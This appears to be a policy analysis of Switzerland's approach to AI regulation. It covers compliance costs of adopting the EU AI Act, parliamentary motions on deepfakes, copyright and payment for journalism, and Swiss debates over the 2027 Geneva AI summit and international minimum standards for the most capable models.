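A company that sells high-risk AI only to Swiss customers would bear most of the cost if Switzerland copied the EU's AI Act. It would have to meet the same standards as an exporter without any immediate gain in market access. Complying would leave it with less work to do if it later expanded into Germany, and it would be safer if a customer used its output in the EU without its knowledge. A company with no plans to expand would still have to pay for compliance, though it may never benefit.

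OFCOM expects that copying the EU's AI rules would probably also create new barriers to trade with countries outside the EU that do not adopt similar rules. A Swiss company that buys American software could face higher prices or less choice. Companies whose AI is not high-risk would avoid the costs of complying with the high-risk rules.

### What exporters say and what the rules might cost

The main exporters' associations have campaigned for the EU package rather than for a particular AI law. Swissmem (2026), which represents the technology industry, welcomed the package's progress and argues that without it Switzerland has no basis for seeking exemptions from discriminatory EU measures. scienceindustries (2025), the association for chemicals, pharmaceuticals and life sciences, warns that central parts of the MRA would lapse without the package. economiesuisse also supports the package and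 argues in *Bilaterale III* that the status quo means erosion.

None of these statements is about AI, and neither Swissmem nor Swiss Medtech, the medical technology association, appears to have taken a public position on how Switzerland should regulate it. Their support for the package is consistent with the evidence on certification, but it does not show that they agree with either economiesuisse or Meier on the EU AI Act.

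There is also no good estimate of how many Swiss firms the Act affects or what they will spend. OFCOM found no reliable data on the size of the Swiss AI market and could not estimate how many Swiss products with AI are only for domestic use. It sent companies a questionnaire about the Act's effects but received very few replies, probably because the companies had no experience of the rules yet.

The best available substitute is the EU's 2021 impact assessment, which OFCOM cites. It put compliance costs at up to 4 to 5% of investment in high-risk AI, with conformity assessments adding another 2 to 5%. On those figures, a firm investing one million euros in a high-risk system would pay up to about 100,000 euros. The estimate predates the final Act and the omnibus, and it excludes the additional cost to Swiss exporters of a representative in the EU.

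OFCOM thinks that companies already subject to the Act would probably have no additional costs if Switzerland copied it. The costs would then fall mainly on firms that sell only in Switzerland, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

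## What members of parliament have asked for

The Federal Council made the February 2025 decision on its own, and parliament will vote on AI rules only when it receives a bill. Until then, members can pass motions, which bind the government if both chambers agree, or postulates, which only require it to examine a question and report back. They can also submit written questions. The chambers are the National Council, with 200 members, and the Council of States, with 46.

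Members have used these tools in two separate debates. One is about what Swiss law should require of companies and authorities in Switzerland. The other is about the international rules Switzerland should push for, especially for the most capable AI models. A member can want strict rules in one debate and light ones in the other.

### Marti's questions about the decision

Marti, a Social Democrat in the National Council, challenged the decision most directly, asking whether an already weak approach would become even weaker. Marti also asked whether the government would settle for a minimal version of the AI Convention, why it put innovation first, and why a draft would take until the end of 2026. datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)* reproduces all nine questions and the government's reply of 14 May 2025.

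In its reply, the government committed itself to little. It said the new rules would mainly affect public bodies, and private companies when their use of AI might affect fundamental rights. It did not rule out banning particular practices, but said it was too early to name any. On the timetable, it said a law of this size takes that long to prepare.

Marti also raised an accusation from civil society groups that negotiators had weakened the AI Convention under American pressure, with Switzerland's help. The government answered that it had achieved its negotiating aims, and that the flexible wording on private companies was meant to let more countries join, particularly from outside Europe. This hardly refutes the accusation, since critics could accept the explanation and still say that the treaty was weakened to keep American support.

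### Deepfakes and the argument for waiting

In May 2023 Raphaël Mahaim of the Greens filed a motion for rules on deepfakes, which are AI-made images, videos or recordings that imitate real people. Mahaim wanted compulsory labels to prevent large-scale deception, with room for satire and art. The government saw no gap in civil or criminal law and asked members to wait for its general analysis of AI. On 6 May 2025 the National Council rejected the motion by 111 votes to 70, according to datenrecht.ch.

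Rösti told the chamber that "minimal regulation" was appropriate and that members could propose deepfake rules once the AI bill reached them. He thought regulating too quickly was more dangerous than regulating too slowly. datenrecht.ch expected other proposals to fail in the same way until a draft existed, and warned that a long delay would therefore be a problem for democracy. Rösti had promised the draft for 2026, but the consultation is now due in spring 2027.

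The National Council has since become less patient, at least about images of people. In autumn 2025, despite Swico's opposition, it passed an amended version of a motion by Regazzi for a strategy against the misuse of people's pictures, according to Swico's *Sessionsrückblick Herbstsession 2025* (2025). In June 2026 it called for a law requiring AI providers to stop their models from generating sexualised deepfakes at will, and for a body to test the models, according to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes* (2026).

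The June demand covers far fewer deepfakes than Mahaim's but would require more of AI companies, which would have to change what their models can produce. It would bind the government only if the Council of States also supported it.

### Gössi's motion on copyright

Petra Gössi, a member of the Council of States for the business-friendly FDP, filed the motion that has gone furthest. She submitted it on 20 December 2024, before the February 2025 decision, but both chambers debated it afterwards, and their changes to it show how they weigh protection against innovation.

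Gössi's original text required AI providers to get rights holders' consent before using journalism and other creative work for generative AI. It also barred providers from relying on copyright exceptions, and it made them subject to Swiss law and Swiss courts whenever they offered such content in Switzerland. She argued that services such as Perplexity, an AI search engine, get around newspapers' paywalls, reword the articles and replace the newspapers as the source of that reporting.

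Homburger considered the motion a threat to the government's whole strategy, and its *Copyright in the Age of AI* called the proposal exceptionally restrictive by international standards. The Federal Council still recommended accepting the motion on 19 February 2025, a week after choosing its light approach to AI. The Council treats copyright as a separate matter, largely outside the AI Convention, so it may not have seen a contradiction.

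The Council of States passed Gössi's original text on 20 March 2025, and the National Council then loosened it. The National Council's committee for science, education and culture (WBK-N) held hearings with business, researchers, media and artists. WBK-N's *Besserer Schutz des geistigen Eigentums vor KI-Missbrauch* (2025) names as the most promising solution a collective scheme that would include works automatically unless rights holders opted out. This reverses Gössi's default, under which nobody could use a work without permission, and is close to what Swico wanted.

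The committee recommended deleting all the specific instructions, by 18 votes to 6 with one abstention. The amended motion still calls for comprehensive protection for journalism and other works, but adds that Switzerland must not fall behind in AI research, development or sales. The National Council adopted it on 16 September 2025 by 121 votes to 66, with 8 abstentions. The corresponding committee of the Council of States (WBK-S) backed the new wording by 13 votes to 0. Its report of the same title (2025) says the committee favoured borrowing foreign solutions to avoid a "Swiss finish". Parliament has since sent the motion to the government.

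A member of a business-friendly party proposed one of the strictest AI rules in the debate. The government supported it, and the National Council amended it to bring it closer to the government's general approach. The final text requires the Federal Council to act but leaves open whether AI companies will need permission, have to pay, or only have to respect an opt-out.

The Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei) gave the end of 2026 as the date for a consultation on the resulting changes to copyright law. If that date holds, draft rules on AI and copyright will appear before the general AI draft.

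### Payment for journalism and the platform bill

Copyright gives newspapers limited protection because it covers the form of an article, not the information in it. The hearings confirmed that AI systems mainly use the information, so a service that rewords a news story may owe the publisher nothing.

In mid-2025 the Federal Council proposed a separate right to payment, under which large online services such as Google would have to pay media companies for using their journalism. The National Council sent the bill back in March 2026, and the Council of States did the same in June without a dissenting vote, according to a later update to Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025). Officials had designed the bill for search engines, and parliament wants them to examine what should happen when companies train AI models on articles or when AI applications rework those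 articles. Justice minister Beat Jans agreed because search engines increasingly use generative AI.

The government is likely to combine this work with Gössi's motion, which would delay the payments by about two years. Sending the bill back could therefore lead to a stricter law for AI companies, but in the meantime Google avoids a bill that was ready for debate. The unanimous vote in the Council of States shows that members agreed the old text was out of date, but they may not agree that AI companies should pay.

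The government's bill on communication platforms and search engines also concerns AI. Bilanz's *Plattformregulierung* (2026), a commentary on the version revised in October 2026, lists Perplexity among the affected services, alongside Instagram, Facebook and Google. Platforms would have to disclose how their recommendation systems work, keep a public archive of advertisements, let users report any content they believe is illegal, and name a legal representative in Switzerland. They could no longer show personalised advertising to minors.

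These duties apply only to services that at least 10% of the population (roughly 900,000 people) use each month. A popular AI search engine could reach that number, but a smaller one with the same faults would be exempt. Bilanz considers the revised bill still too weak. In summer 2026, the Council of States also passed a motion by Gmür-Schönenberger on protecting young people on digital platforms. Swico opposes the motion, according to its *Sessionsrückblick Sommersession 2026* (2026).

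### Members who want more AI, sooner

Other members worry that Switzerland is adopting AI too slowly, which is close to the opposite of Marti's complaint. Nantermod of the FDP wants a report on the rules that may hold back the use of the most powerful models, especially American ones, in Swiss companies and public offices. The postulate, reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Postulate Nantermod (26.3383)*, also asks the government to examine case by case whether to change those rules.

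Christ, a Green Liberal, asked for a national AI strategy and a competence centre to coordinate it. The government agreed with the aim but rejected new bodies, according to datenrecht.ch's *Motion Christ (25.3288)*.

In March 2026 both chambers backed a motion for the federal government and various partners to build a sovereign digital infrastructure for AI, despite the Federal Council's opposition. Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will eine souveräne Schweizer KI-Infrastruktur* (2026) reports that the National Council's committee had supported the motion only by a very narrow majority. Parliament is evidently willing to overrule the government on AI, but it has not yet done so to impose general duties on companies that use AI, such as telling job applicants that software has scored them.

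### Rösti's lean rules and the Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next international AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. A consultation that opens in spring could still be under way during the summit.

At the first Global Dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, Rösti called for people to be at the centre and for companies, researchers and civil society to have a real part in the process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports that two days later he supported international regulation of AI, but within as lean a framework as possible. He had made much the same case for Swiss law in the deepfake debate.

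The AI summits have moved away from safety. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, was about the risks of rapidly advancing AI. The Paris summit of February 2025 no longer concentrated on those risks, as the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA) notes in *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a discussion paper for the Federal Council. Members of parliament who want the Geneva summit to focus on severe risks are asking the government to return to the summits' original subject.

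### Two initiatives, two replies

In autumn 2026 members launched two initiatives on the summit, and the government answered them differently.

| | De Ventura's motion | The motions from all party groups |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories | National Council members from every party group |
| Demand | Use the summit to start a process towards a binding treaty on severe risks | Work for minimum standards on the risks of the most capable models, with Switzerland taking the lead |
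| Government's reply | Recommends rejection but shares part of the aim | Recommends acceptance, according to Andrey |

De Ventura's text, quoted in Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026), calls for an agreement that is as ambitious as possible and binding under international law. The other initiative is a set of parallel motions. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council and one of those behind the motions, describes them in his column *Parldigi direkt* (2026) as a demand for ambition and matching funding. According to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), Rösti has a fairly small budget for the summit but is convinced that it will succeed.

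The most likely reason for the different replies is the legal form of the proposals. If de Ventura's motion passed, the government would have to pursue a binding treaty, whatever other countries thought of it. Minimum standards can be voluntary, technical or a first step towards a treaty, so a government that wants lean rules can support them without yet choosing between these options.

The two camps may be closer than the replies suggest. Andrey wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks from AI, like those that already exist for nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemical and biological substances. Nuclear energy has binding treaties, but the Basel committee's banking standards have no legal force until countries write them into their own laws. Andrey hopes that Geneva can become for AI what Basel is for banks, which would not require the treaty de Ventura wants.

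Manufacturers now largely test their own AI models. Andrey would also like Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity to test them independently, with findings that are recognised internationally. He also proposes a decentralised research organisation modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Switzerland would contribute its open-source language model Apertus and the supercomputer Alps.

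Andrey writes that the Federal Council hesitated at first and then became keen on the summit, and he credits the motions with prompting much of what followed. He has an obvious interest in this account. Neither chamber is known to have voted on either initiative by early December 2026, so the government's recommendations are still only advice to parliament.

### Why this is not a vote for a stricter Swiss law

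Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026), published by the news site Watson on 2 October 2026, reported that members from all party groups want global AI risks at the centre of the summit. Their motions do not ask for a different Swiss law, although the headline, about Rösti's weak AI regulation and growing political pressure, could easily be read as describing a revolt against the February 2025 decision.

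Support for international rules shows that concern about the most capable models extends across the parties, but not that the same members want more duties for Swiss companies. Minimum standards would mainly burden the few companies that develop such models, most of them American or Chinese, and would not help a job applicant in Bern whom an employer's software has ranked last. A member may even prefer international rules because they spare Swiss firms national duties that their competitors do not have.

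The signatures do not show whether members want stricter domestic law. Andrey hopes the summit will also clarify at home what role Switzerland wants to play, and some of his allies may want stricter domestic law too. Members signed as individuals, so the signatures do not commit their party groups. The votes on deepfakes and copyright are better evidence about Swiss law, and they suggest that the National Council will act against specific harms but is wary of detailed rules.

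### The parliamentary group on AI

In October 2026, nearly 30 of the 246 members of parliament founded a parliamentary group on AI, a cross-party forum with no formal role in making law. Its president is Dominik Blunschy, a National Council member from the Centre party. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reports that the founders chose the timing because the consultation and the summit were approaching.

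The group wants to promote good conditions for AI and its responsible use. It plans to hold two events a year during parliamentary sessions and to organise visits to companies and institutions, so that members can see how AI works in practice. Blunschy says that parliament must understand the technology before deciding on rules for it. Most members will need help with a draft that covers risk assessments and supervision.

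The difficulty is that the backers providing this help have an interest in what the law will require of suppliers and users. They are Salesforce, an American company that sells business software, and SwissAI, an association of organisations that use AI. Less than three weeks before the group's launch, Inside IT reported that Salesforce welcomed Swiss AI regulation, so the company is not simply hostile to rules, though it may still want the law to stay light.

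None of this proves the charge of intensive lobbying that Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch CH made in June. The group's backers are publicly known, it has promised to invite experts from society and research as well as business, and it has no record yet to judge. Its first event was planned for the winter session of 2026. If the speakers are mostly vendors and their customers, members will learn more about how AI can benefit companies than about how it can harm job applicants.
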